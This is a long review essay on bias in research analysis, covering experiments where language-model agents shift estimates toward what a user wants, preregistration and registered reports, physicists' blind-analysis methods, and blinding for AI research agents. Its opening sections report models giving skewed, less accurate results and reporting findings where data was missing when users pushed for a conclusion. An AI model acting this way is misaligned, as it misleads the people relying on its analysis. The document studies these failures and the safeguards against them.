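Nobody knows how immigration affects support for welfare, so neither experiment could show that a belief had made an agent wrong. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, avoided this problem by simulating prices in 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. After the merger, prices gradually rose by 7% to 10% in three departments and were unaffected in three others. The average effect was 4.17% by the end of the period, but a sound, simple analysis of the whole period would give about 2%.

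Fourteen language models analysed the same data to answer the same question, under prompts that differed by a few words. The user wanted "to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger" in one prompt, to show that they do in another, and to show that they do not in a third. Most of the models did the analysis 30 times under each prompt. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate under the neutral prompt, but all four reported much smaller effects when the user wanted to show none. Only the wording changed, so it must have caused the shift, which in this case made the models less accurate.

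Allen and Peterson suggest that capable models are easier to steer because they can find more ways to analyse the data and are better at predicting what a user wants to hear. That is plausible, but a comparison of 14 models cannot establish it. The more accurate models were also newer, and their developers may have trained them differently in ways unrelated to accuracy.

Pressure of this kind can also lead an agent to report a result when it should report none. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) includes tasks in which the data or code is missing and the correct response is to point that out. When the prompt pushed for confirmation, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell from 100% to 70%, and Codex's fell from 90% to 60%. Neither agent's accuracy across all tasks fell, so the drops are visible only when these tasks are scored separately.

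### Which causes the experiments separate

Accounts of p-hacking among human researchers often blame career pressure. Agents have no careers, yet those given opposing beliefs still reached diverging conclusions, so career pressure is not necessary for this pattern. However, the training text includes work by people who argue for a position, and an agent told that it holds strong views may imitate them. An experiment that assigns the belief cannot distinguish such imitation from an expectation that distorts the agent's own judgement.

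The user's request is the best-isolated cause, since Allen and Peterson changed nothing else. But "I want to show" is both a hint about what the user hopes for and an instruction to deliver it. Evidence from ordinary conversation suggests that hints matter too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models agree more with users who seem more committed to a position, and less when the same input is phrased as a question. A user who tells a research agent which result they expect may therefore influence it unintentionally.

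None of the experiments isolates the influence of literature the models remember from training. Miao and colleagues chose questions with a published debate, which the language models had probably met in training, and the agents in Alizadeh's experiment could search the web. Shuffling the data removes the effect but does not erase what a model remembers about it. Allen and Peterson, however, relabeled their hospitals as shops and their prices as revenue, and the overall pattern stayed the same, so what the models had read about hospital mergers cannot explain it. None of the experiments tests whether an agent stops looking for errors once its estimate matches a famous published value, as physicists may have done with the speed of light.

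Habits learned in training are a likely cause, but nobody has tested this directly in data analysis. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. A direct test would have to compare the same model before and after such training. Claude Code and Codex behaved differently under the confirmatory prompt, but they have different language models and surrounding software, so the reason is unclear. Training may also have made agents more careful. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) credits them with some caution about p-hacking, but warns that their self-corrections offer no statistical guarantee.

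The experiments also reveal little about stopping bias. Miao's agents could not stop early, because each had to fit exactly 100 models. Alizadeh's agents could decide when to stop, and both fitted fewer models on average when a belief was stated, about 43 instead of 55 for Claude Code and 14 instead of 18 for Codex. These differences could be due to chance. Even a real difference would not demonstrate stopping bias, which requires an agent to stop when it likes the answer.

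In all of these experiments, the experimenter supplied the belief or the wish. Without one, the agents showed little sign of leaning towards the hypothesis. Under the default prompt they supported it in 5 of 40 runs, close to the rate among human teams (8 of 72). But that hypothesis also came from the user. Systems such as the AI Scientist test their own ideas, and these experiments did not examine whether an agent favours an idea because it came up with it.

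## Writing down the analysis before seeing results

When Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code for favourable results, most of its analysis plans did not define what would count as support. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics have long used written plans to settle such questions before they see results. How well this works depends heavily on how detailed the plan is and whether anyone compares it with the published paper.

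### Three forms of advance commitment

A preregistration is a study plan that researchers record before they see any data and cannot alter afterwards. It states the hypothesis, the outcome they will measure, the sample size, the rules for excluding data and the statistical test. They upload it to a registry such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which stamps it with the date. Usually nobody reviews it. If the researchers later depart from the plan, they should say so in the paper and label unplanned analyses as exploratory, meaning that those analyses suggest a hypothesis but do not test it.

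A registered report adds peer review at the planning stage. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. Researchers submit their introduction, methods and analysis plan before collecting data, when reviewers can still ask for a better design. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Later changes can only be minor, and the editor must approve them.

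Researchers running a clinical trial commit to their analysis in stages. Before recruiting the first patient, they should enter the trial in a public registry and name its primary outcome, the measurement on which they will base the main conclusion. The trial's statisticians then write a much longer statistical analysis plan, which covers matters such as patient dropout and missing measurements. Under ICH E9, the international guideline on statistics in drug trials, they should finalise this plan before anyone reveals which patients received which treatment, and record both dates. Until then they are blinded, so they can still adapt the plan to surprises in the data. They should record any later change in a dated amendment or report it as an unplanned analysis.

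### Bare registration and detailed plans

The American Economic Association's registry requires only an outline of a study. Researchers can choose whether to attach a full analysis plan, which nobody vets. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) used this to compare the effects of registration and analysis plans. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Researchers had registered 83 of these studies before the trial ended, 44 of them with a plan.

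If researchers p-hack, too many results should fall just above the usual threshold for significance, a z statistic of 1.96, and too few just below it. Among results near the threshold, the share that were significant was two percentage points lower in registered trials than in unregistered ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among registered trials, the share was about ten points lower in those with an analysis plan than in those without one. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones for trials with a plan, 2.09 times as likely for trials registered without one, and 1.67 times as likely for unregistered trials.

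This is weaker support for detailed plans than it first appears. On the threshold test, trials with a plan did not differ significantly from unregistered trials. Only trials registered without a plan stood out, and filling in a short form can hardly have made researchers p-hack more. Researchers who attach plans probably differ in other ways from those who do not. The comparison was also exploratory, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge, and registrations were often vague or incomplete. Some listed outcomes as broad as "female empowerment", and about a third of the estimates in registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not describe.

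Registered reports show a much larger difference. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, which could explain part of the gap.

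That explanation is less convincing for parapsychology, where one journal tried an early version of the format. *Registered reports*, a study of those papers, found that 8.4% of 131 tests were significant, compared with 28.4% of 232 tests in papers without advance review. Most scientists think the effects being tested, such as telepathy, do not exist. If they are right, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance, and the rate in the registered papers is close to that.

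Ordinary preregistration has not shown similar results in psychology. *Preregistration in practice* compared preregistered studies that had earned a prize or badge with similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but not fewer positive results or smaller effects. One likely reason is that authors or journals can still leave a preregistered study unpublished if it finds nothing, whereas a journal agrees to publish a registered report before seeing the results. Much of the gap between 44% and 96% may therefore come from the promise to publish rather than from more disciplined analysis.

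In a prominent 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Protzko and colleagues credited preregistration, large samples and open methods with high replicability. They reported that four laboratories had used these practices to discover 16 new effects, and that 86% of the attempts to replicate the effects had succeeded. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Protzko and colleagues had stated that they preregistered all their analyses, but they had not preregistered the central one, on replicability. They agreed to the retraction for that reason but disputed the editors' other concerns, including that they had chosen measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. Even if they had preregistered that analysis, the study could not have shown that the practices caused the high replication rate, because it had no comparison group of laboratories that did not use them.

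### Plans that nobody compares with the paper

A trial's public registration lets outsiders check whether the published outcomes are the planned ones. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. The trials' researchers had correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and had added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. Changing an outcome is legitimate if researchers declare it, so *COMPare* counted declared changes as correct reporting. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction.

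Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. All five journals endorsed the reporting standard that the trials had breached.

Other audits find fewer discrepancies, partly because most count only primary outcomes. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 70 audits covering 6,314 studies, most of them clinical trials, and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. Many of the audits did not record whether the authors had disclosed the change, but disclosure seems to be rare. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found that among 212 trials of COVID-19 treatments and vaccines,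 104 had switched a primary outcome and only 16 of those gave a reason.

Researchers may switch an outcome for reasons other than chasing significance, such as a measurement proving impractical. But an earlier review, cited by Goldacre and colleagues, found eight studies that had checked the direction of the switches, and in half the trials the switch favoured significant results.

Making the plan available to reviewers may not be enough. In one trial, medical journals sent peer reviewers information about each study's registration, and this did not reduce discrepancies between the registered plan and the paper. Comparing the two took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. A program could do much of this in minutes if the plan were in a fixed format.

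### Choosing the design with the answer in mind

In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, the philosopher of science Maziarz argues that researchers who follow a complete plan exactly can still steer the result by choosing which design to register. He calls this "pre-hacking". Experienced researchers often know roughly how a choice will affect the outcome. A drug company, for example, can enrol only the patients most likely to benefit. It can also test an older antihistamine, which causes a dry mouth, against a sugar pill instead of a placebo that dries the mouth too, so that patients can guess which one they received. Because journals reward results that contradict earlier ones, Maziarz expects competing teams to register different designs and fill the literature with conflicting findings, all properly preregistered.

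Researchers can defeat preregistration by trying many analyses in private and registering the one that worked. This works best when they have already seen the data the plan covers. Collecting new data is a good defence, because a pattern that arose by chance in the old data will usually not recur. Researchers can also disclose what they tried before registering. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes including this disclosure in every registration. A dishonest researcher can still lie, but has to do so in a public record that others may later compare with the raw outputs.

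Neither defence works against a design that reliably produces the answer the researcher wants, since it will do so again in new data. The psychologist Daniël Lakens, whom Maziarz cites, offers a different defence, which is that preregistration lets readers judge whether the test could have shown the hypothesis to be wrong. This is a good defence for choices of analysis, which an ordinary paper can conceal, but it helps less with the sugar pill, which readers could see in any paper. Maziarz accepts that preregistration makes p-hacking harder, and his objection is best read as a limit on what a single plan can achieve, since finding out whether a result depends on the design requires trying another design.

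### Registering experiments on language models

Pre-hacking is much easier when an experiment costs almost nothing. Vaccaro writes about studies that use language models as subjects, such as tests of whether they share human biases. To show how much the results depend on the set-up, she tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions of the experiment. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the anchoring index she used, but the models' scores ranged from below zero to above one, so a researcher could have picked versions that supported almost any conclusion.

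Vaccaro's template therefore asks for details that a form for human experiments would omit:

- the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is
- what happens when a model refuses to answer or gives an unreadable reply, including how often to retry
- how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand, and whether those results shaped the hypothesis
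- rules for adapting the design, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%

The economist John Horton and colleagues object that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to require it, because nothing else discourages a researcher from running hundreds of versions. Vaccaro is right about the incentive, but a researcher can still run the whole experiment before registering it, and the date on the plan will not reveal this.

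*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way around this. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, then register it with precise criteria for which future models qualify. They run the confirmatory analysis on the first qualifying model to appear. Nobody can have tuned the procedure to that model, because it was not available when they registered.

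To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks in which any positive finding had to be false. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories, where the second day was lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. They called a combination hacked if it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of pairs. When a combination was hacked on one model, it was not hacked on the next in 73.9% of cases in the first task and 72.7% in the second. They also preregistered a test, in which seven combinations were hacked on the last model before registration and six of those were not hacked on the first qualifying model released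 afterwards.

In the food task, most of these hacks look like luck. Someone tossing a coin 100 times gets 53 or more heads nearly a third of the time. In the published results, 44 of the 184 usable runs (24%) reached the threshold. Combinations that had reached it on one model reached it again on the next 27% of the time, hardly more often than any other combination. Switching to a new model seems to have helped in the same way new data would, by removing chance results that the researcher had picked out. This protection is useful, but it left about a quarter of the false findings in place.

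Researchers need to register the analysis as well as wait for a newer model. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one hacked combination, so a researcher who was free to search would probably have found one. In the period studied, the median wait for the next model was about ten days. The protocol only helps when a language model produces the data. An agent analysing an existing survey gains nothing from a new model, because it can already search the survey answers.

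### A plan for a research agent

Registered reports are a poor fit for agents that finish an experiment in hours. They had not caught on in AI research anyway. When the computer scientist Gundersen surveyed the twenty top-ranked AI journals some years ago, none accepted them. Most AI researchers publish at conferences, which review papers once, to a single deadline. Simple registration is much easier to automate. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems register each hypothesis in a public database before running any test. Software could do this automatically, so skipping it would have to be deliberate. They have not tested the proposal.

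The content of the plan matters at least as much as registering it. Miao and colleagues' agents still reached different results when the instructions fixed the quantity to estimate, because the agents could still choose the model. The table shows a fuller plan for an invented experiment, in which an agent tests whether a new training schedule makes an image classifier more accurate.

| Item | What the plan fixes |
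|---|---|
| Metric | Accuracy on 10,000 sealed test images, measured after the final training step |
| Baseline | The standard schedule, with the same 20 tuning trials as the new one |
| Seeds | Seeds 1 to 10 for both schedules, compared in pairs |
| Exclusions | Hardware crashes only, rerun with the same seed; runs that train badly still count |
| Decision threshold | Supported if the mean gain is at least 0.5 percentage points and its 95% interval lies above zero; otherwise not supported |
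| Earlier attempts | 14 versions of the schedule, tried on separate validation images |
| Deviations | A log to which the agent can add entries but from which it cannot delete |

Each entry in the plan fixes a choice that the agent could otherwise make after seeing the results. A seed sets the random starting point of a training run. If the plan did not specify the number of seeds, the agent could keep adding them until the average looked good. If the plan did not name the final training step, the agent could report whichever step scored best. An untuned baseline would make almost any new method look like an improvement.

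The agent sends the plan and the code to a storage service, where it cannot edit them. The service records the time and a hash of each file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. A date in the agent's own folder would prove little, since the agent could rewrite the file. A separate program then trains the models and withholds every test score until all 20 runs have finished.

*SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that run long experiments, already implements parts of this safeguard. Its software would not start unless 167 locked files matched their recorded hashes, and the team locked the analysis code before any formal score existed. The lock did not cover the preregistration documents, whose hashes the team recorded only afterwards.

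In the invented experiment, the new schedule first gains 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.57, which does not support the hypothesis. The agent then checks the code and finds a bug that applied the new schedule's warm-up phase twice. The agent may fix it, because no plan should oblige anyone to stand by a result they know is wrong. Before doing so, it records in the log what the error was, which lines it will change, and that it looked for the error after seeing a disappointing score. It also keeps the original result on record.

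With the bug fixed, the same seeds give a gain of 0.58 points, which passes the threshold. Without a plan, the agent would probably stop here and report only this number. But it has looked for bugs only in the code that produced the disappointing result. The log entry therefore prompts it to check the baseline's code just as thoroughly, and it finds that the program had resized the baseline's test images incorrectly. The agent fixes this bug too, registers an amended plan with the same metric and threshold but with seeds 11 to 20, and bases its conclusion on this final run.

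| Run | Mean gain (points) | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, seeds 1–10 | 0.21 | −0.15 to 0.57 | Not supported |
| First bug fixed, seeds 1–10 | 0.58 | 0.22 to 0.94 | Supported |
| Both bugs fixed, seeds 11–20 | 0.37 | 0.01 to 0.73 | Not supported |

The report gives all three results and explains why the last one counts. *Gubernaut* (2026), a study of a controller for language-model agents, followed a similar rule when it added a fourth family of models. The new stage had its own registration and could add results but not change earlier ones.

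But the plan does not prevent stopping bias. If the baseline bug had been the only one, the first run might well have passed the threshold. The agent would then have had no reason to look for the bug unless it had to finish checking the code before seeing the score.

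## How physicists hide the answer from themselves

Researchers who must finish checking their work before seeing the result cannot use the result to decide when to stop. The physicist Frank Dunnington worked this way in the early 1930s, when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The calculation required the angle between the electron source and the detector. Dunnington asked his machinist to build in an angle near 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish, as Roodman recounts in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* (2003). Until then, he could see everything else in the experiment but could not calculate the ratio.

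Most modern experiments are too complicated for physicists to hide the result by withholding one number. Physicists have therefore developed several forms of blind analysis, which hide different things and fail in different ways.

### A box around the signal

The modern practice began around 1990 with E791, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Its physicists were looking for decays of a long-lived particle, the neutral kaon, into a muon and an electron, which the standard theory of particle physics did not predict. They could expect to see one such event if one in 100 billion kaons decayed this way. With a signal this rare, keeping or dropping a single event could change the result.

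For each event, the team calculated the mass of the supposed parent particle and how much of its momentum pointed away from the beam direction. Real decays would fall within a small rectangle on a plot of these two quantities, so the team hid all events in that rectangle. They used the events outside it, most of which were ordinary kaon decays that resembled the signal, to tune their cuts. When they finally looked inside the rectangle, they found no events, so they published an upper limit on how often the decay occurs.

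Klein and Roodman recommend this method for most searches for rare decays of known particles. Physicists must know in advance where the signal would appear and be able to estimate the background inside the box without looking there. They should also make the box larger than the region they expect to use, because they can shrink it later while still blind but cannot enlarge it.

When physicists search for a new particle of unknown mass, they don't know which part of the data to hide. In the Higgs search, data from 2011 had already hinted at a particle of about 125 gigaelectronvolts, so physicists hid the range around that mass in their new data, according to Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts*.

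KOTO, a Japanese search for another rare kaon decay, underestimated its background. When the team opened the box, they did not know about two sources: charged kaons, and stray neutral kaons from the edge of the beam. They studied both afterwards, and *Study of the K_L→π⁰νν̅ Decay at the J-PARC KOTO Experiment* (2020) labels them as late additions. *Rare Kaon Decays* (2022) gives the final estimate as 1.22 background events, including 0.87 and 0.26 from the two new sources. The box contained three candidate events. A background of 1.22 would produce three or more about one time in eight. Without the late additions, the estimate would have been 0.09, and the odds about one in 9,000.

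An unblinded team could have made the same mistake, but it might have noticed the strange events earlier. The KOTO physicists had to explain them after seeing the result. Their explanation led them to install a new detector in 2021 to reduce the charged-kaon background.

### A secret number in the answer

Physicists who measure a quantity precisely usually need to see all their data, so they hide the numerical result instead. KTeV, an experiment at Fermilab near Chicago, first used this method to measure ε′/ε, which describes a slight difference in how matter and antimatter behave when kaons decay. Two earlier experiments had disagreed about its value, and theorists' predictions ranged from a few ten-thousandths to about 15 ten-thousandths. The KTeV software therefore displayed only

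hidden value = ±1 × true value + C

where "true value" means the result that the analysis would otherwise have displayed. A random number generator picked the sign and the constant C, and kept both secret. C came from a bell curve centred on zero with a width of about 60 ten-thousandths, much wider than the range of plausible answers.

Suppose an analyst sees a hidden value of −61, in ten-thousandths, then improves a correction, and the hidden value moves to −64. The table gives four of the many combinations that would produce these two numbers.

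| Secret sign | Secret C | True value before | True value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −81 | 20 | 17 |
| +1 | −66 | 5 | 2 |
| −1 | −41 | 20 | 23 |
| −1 | −56 | 5 | 8 |

An analyst who hopes for 15 cannot tell whether the correction brought the result closer, because the result may have started too high or too low and may have moved up or down. The hidden value on its own also reveals little about the true value. With a C of this width and an equal chance of either sign, −61 is almost equally likely whether the true value is 20 or 5.

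The analyst can still see that the correction moved the result by three units, and so can judge how sensitive the measurement is to it. The statistical uncertainty is unchanged, because adding a constant or flipping the sign does not affect the scatter in the data. KTeV's physicists could compare the data with simulations for each type of decay separately, but could not combine the four decay rates into the ratio that gives ε′/ε.

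They did have to reveal the sign early to finish assessing their systematic errors, which come from the instrument or method and do not average out with more data. From then on, they could see whether a change raised or lowered the result, but not how far it was from any expected value. Someone who wanted a larger number could have pushed the result upwards, but could not have aimed for 15.

The secret number can also be in the apparatus, as it was for Dunnington. In 1985 physicists in Irvine, California, tested Newton's law of gravity to about one part in 10,000 with a 43-gram mass that they knew only to 1%. Someone outside the team kept the exact value. The range of possible offsets must be much larger than the expected effect. *A lab-based test of the gravitational redshift with a miniature clock network* (2022) measured how height affects the rate of atomic clocks and used a range ten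 times the expected effect.

### Plots and partial answers

A plot can reveal a result even when a secret offset hides the number. BABAR, an experiment in California, measured how differently particles called B mesons and their antiparticles decay over time. Physicists expected the quantity it measured, sin2β, to be near 0.7. The team needed to inspect the decay times to check its model, but plotting the two kinds of meson separately would have shown roughly how large the difference was.

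BABAR's software therefore reversed the time axis for one kind of meson, which made the two curves nearly coincide, and shifted both by a secret amount to hide the zero point. The fit used the true times. Analysts could not draw the fitted curve over the data, because the smooth curve would have revealed the answer, so they plotted only the differences between curve and data. By the third published result, they had switched to a simpler method, plotting all the mesons together, which removed the asymmetry and still let them check the fit.

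Physicists can also split the answer between two groups. An experiment at Brookhaven measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The result depends on the ratio of two frequencies, one for the turning of the muon's spin and one for protons in the same magnetic field. A different group measured each frequency, and nobody combined the two until both groups had finished. Each group also added a secret offset to its frequency, so the groups could discuss their work without revealing the answer. This works only for results with separate parts, and the protection disappears if either group learns the other's true number.

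### Spoiled counts and samples of the data

When the result depends on counting events, adding an offset to the final answer hides little, because analysts can see the count. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada estimated the number of neutrinos arriving from the Sun by counting the neutrons these neutrinos released in a tank of heavy water. Cosmic rays release neutrons too, so the team normally discarded everything recorded in the 20 seconds after a cosmic-ray muon passed through. For the blind analysis, they left a short, secret gap in this rule, so an unknown number of cosmic-ray neutrons stayed in the data, roughly as many as they expected from the neutrinos.

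Adding events does not fully hide the true count, because analysts know it cannot be higher than the count they see. If that count looks too low, they may search harder for lost signal than for extra background. The team therefore also removed a secret fraction of all events, between 20% and 40%. After they restored the data, the result was 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second. Their earlier measurement was 5.09 million, and the difference was well within the uncertainties.

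Dark matter searches have used false events in place of a hidden box. The LUX team had to look at all its data to recognise stray particles, so it mixed in about a hundred events from a calibration run. One person guarded the list of false events, according to *Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies* (2019). In *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018), artificial events replaced 393 real ones. Analysts knew that the real events would return but not how many, so they had little reason to tune their cuts to the events in front of them. Physicists also plant events to test whether an analysis can find a signal, but these searches used them to hide the number of real events. The method fails if analysts can tell the false events from the real ones.

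The simplest method is to develop the whole analysis on a known fraction of the data and then apply it unchanged to the rest. It suits searches for new particles, where nobody knows which region of the data to hide. LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, tuned one early search on 10% of its data and left that part out of the final result. The sample must be random and cover any changes in the detector over time. It must also be large enough for the background to show up, which is difficult. If a tenth of the data contains no background events, the expected number in the rest could still be as high as about 21, at 90% confidence.

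Klein and Roodman note that this method by itself only prevents analysts from tuning cuts to chance fluctuations. They can calculate a rough answer from their sample, so they may still stop looking for errors when they like that answer.

### Opening the box

Unblinding is hard to undo, so many large teams do not leave the decision to the analysts. At BABAR, analysts presented their work to colleagues while the result was still hidden, revised it in response, and unblinded the result once a wider group or a review committee was satisfied. Before unblinding, a team should have finalized its cuts, corrections, background estimates and uncertainties. In *DarkSide-50 532-day Dark Matter Search with Low-Radioactivity Argon* (2018), unblinding meant changing the access permissions on a set of files and running the finished code.

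Physicists differ on what they may change after unblinding. The clock team took no more data and did not change its analysis, value or uncertainties. Klein and Roodman are more permissive. In their view, a team that finds a mistake after unblinding should correct it before publishing, but the paper should state which steps came after unblinding. Ideally, a team decides in advance what it will do if it finds background that an obvious cut would have removed. It can keep those events and count them as background, or apply the cut and work out how the late change affects the statistics. It should not adjust a cut to remove a particular event.

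LUX faced such a decision when the team removed its false events and noticed two groups of faulty events that its cuts had missed. The team added two cuts and disclosed them in *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (2016). It tuned them only on calibration data, so the search data prompted the cuts but did not determine where they were set. This protects against bias better than disclosure alone, which warns readers about a possible bias without reducing it.

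A team can also postpone unblinding. Stephan Schlamminger, a physicist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), spent ten years repeating a French measurement of the gravitational constant. He worried that he would unconsciously steer his result towards the French one, so a colleague subtracted a secret number from the recorded weights of some of the masses and sealed that number in an envelope. According to NIST, Schlamminger was about to open the envelope in 2022 when he realised he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened it at a conference in July 2024. His result, published in April 2026 after two more years of analysis, was 0.0235% lower than the French value.

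The work in those last two years was not blind. But if Schlamminger had seen the disagreement from the start, he could have kept looking for errors until it disappeared.

### The final muon measurement at Fermilab

Fermilab's repeat of the Brookhaven muon experiment used some of the most elaborate blinding of recent years. Brookhaven's result had differed from theory by about 3.5 standard deviations, a possible sign of unknown particles, so physicists had strong reasons to hope for a particular answer.

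*Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the result was hidden from the analysts. The electronics that timed the muons' decays ran on a clock with a nominal frequency of 40 MHz. Three people who are not among the paper's authors set it to a secret value between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz, which shifted every measured frequency by an unknown proportion. The possible values covered 50 parts per million, about 400 times the final uncertainty. Five teams then analysed the spin data, each with its own secret offset in the software. After completing their analyses and passing an independent review, they switched to a common offset and compared results. The clock setting was still secret, so this comparison did not reveal the answer.

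The teams could run some checks before sharing an offset. *Fermilab Muon g-2 final result* (Lusiani, 2025) describes a test that compares two analyses across several sets of data. If one team's offset is +7 and another's is −12, their results should differ by about 19 on every set. If they differ by 19 on three sets and 25 on the fourth, and chance cannot explain the discrepancy, one of the analyses has a problem. The checks either succeeded or led to fixes that the teams understood.

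The collaboration approved the result before unblinding it on 20 May 2025. The final value, which combines all six years of data, has an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. It agrees with theorists' 2025 prediction, although an older method of prediction still gives conflicting answers. The physicists investigated one subset of the data that looked like an outlier, found no fault and kept it, even though it moved the latest result by 24 parts per billion.

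While working on the last data, the collaboration found three corrections to its earlier results, which had also come from blind analyses. One correction fixed a sign error. Together they moved the 2021 result by 50 parts per billion and the 2023 result by 98. The physicists already knew the earlier values, so they could see which way each correction moved those values. But they settled all three corrections before the last unblinding, so they could not know whether the changes would bring the old results closer to the new one.

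### Is blinding worth the trouble?

Blind analyses take longer to design and carry out, and physicists may spend time studying events that turn out to be false. Some checks must also wait until after unblinding. Klein and Roodman reply that in their examples the only delay came from analysts checking their work more carefully before they looked at the result. The extra checking is partly a benefit, but Klein and Roodman are advocates of the method and give no measurements of the time lost. BABAR's physicists had reservations at first but later made blinding standard.

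A more serious worry is that physicists will miss a large signal because they are not allowed to look at it. Klein and Roodman quote Burton Richter, whose team was searching for a rare decay of the pion. An earlier experiment had reported that fewer than one in a million pions decayed this way, so the team concentrated on reducing background. Then a group at CERN, the European physics laboratory, found that about one in 10,000 did. Richter looked again, and the signal was obvious. In his account, nobody had hidden the data, and the team missed the signal because it trusted the earlier limit. That is closer to the problem blinding is meant to solve, although *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (Golub, 2023) treats this as a case in which blinding got in the way. A hidden box could still cause such a miss, and looking at a small sample of the data would be a reasonable precaution.

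Golub argues that physicists do not need blinding at all. He points out that Klein and Roodman's evidence for bias is inconclusive, and that the big jumps in their historical measurements came with large gains in accuracy, which suggests that new techniques caused the jumps rather than biased experimenters. He adds that blinding makes it harder to find systematic errors, many of which come to light only during the analysis, and cites KTeV's early removal of the secret sign as an example. He also objects that the Irvine group published its first blind result even though it later improved the analysis.

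Golub is right about the evidence, since shared techniques could explain why old measurements cluster. His examples of harm from blinding are weaker. KTeV removed only the part of its blinding that caused trouble. The Irvine group published both its original result and its improvements, so readers could see what had changed after unblinding. Golub ends by quoting his mentor's saying that experimental physics is all about character. But honest people can easily deceive themselves too, and Dunnington hid the angle from himself because he knew this.

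Whether blinding is worthwhile therefore depends as much on how much it hinders the analysis as on how common bias is. A secret offset interferes little when analysts can do nearly all their work without knowing the answer, so it is worth using even if the bias may be small. A hidden box is harder to justify when the background is poorly understood, as it was in the KOTO experiment.

### Errors that blinding leaves in place

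Blinding removes the experimenter's bias but not instrument faults, coding mistakes or wrong assumptions. When KTeV reanalysed the data behind its first blind result, ε′/ε fell from 28.0 to 23.2 ten-thousandths. *Measurements of Direct CP Violation, CPT Symmetry, and Other Parameters* acknowledges that this change was larger than the systematic uncertainty of 2.8 that the team had first stated. Most of the change came from better methods and chance variation in the simulations, but *Recent KTEV Results* also identifies a mistake in one background estimate.

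The new measurement of the gravitational constant may contain an error of this kind. Schlamminger's team used the same instrument as the French group, which had sent it to NIST in 2016, according to Scientific American's *One scientist’s 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity*. The team replaced some parts and rewrote the software, but any fault in what remained could affect both groups' results. The team also measured the force in two ways, by letting the masses twist a thin metal strip and by applying a voltage to hold them still. *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (2026) finds that the differences between the two sets of results fit a constant extra twisting force better than one that grows with the gravitational pull. The secret number in the envelope could not have removed such a force. To test whether the force is real, physicists would have to repeat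 both measurements with the masses at different distances.

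## Blinding an AI research agent

Particle physicists have begun to apply their blinding rules to AI agents. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney et al., 2026) describes JFC (Just Furnish Context), a system that analyses archived collider data. A user describes a measurement in a short prompt. Agents running on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 then plan the analysis, write the code, estimate the uncertainties and draft the report. This takes roughly ten hours. A human has to step in only once, just before the agents see the full result.

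### From simulated data to the full result

An agent first defines the signal region, the part of the data where the signal would appear, and no agent may look at the data there. The agents design the analysis using simulations and the data outside this region. They then run the statistical fit on simulated data that match the theoretical expectation exactly, which shows how precise the measurement should be.

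Once a panel of reviewer agents has accepted this work, the system runs the analysis on a random 10% of the data in the signal region. This should expose technical problems, such as a failed fit, without revealing the full result. The system then stops and gives a physicist a summary, the 10% results and a checklist of seven conditions. The physicist can approve the analysis, ask for changes or end it. The agents analyse all the data only after the physicist approves.

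### The first Higgs result and the second

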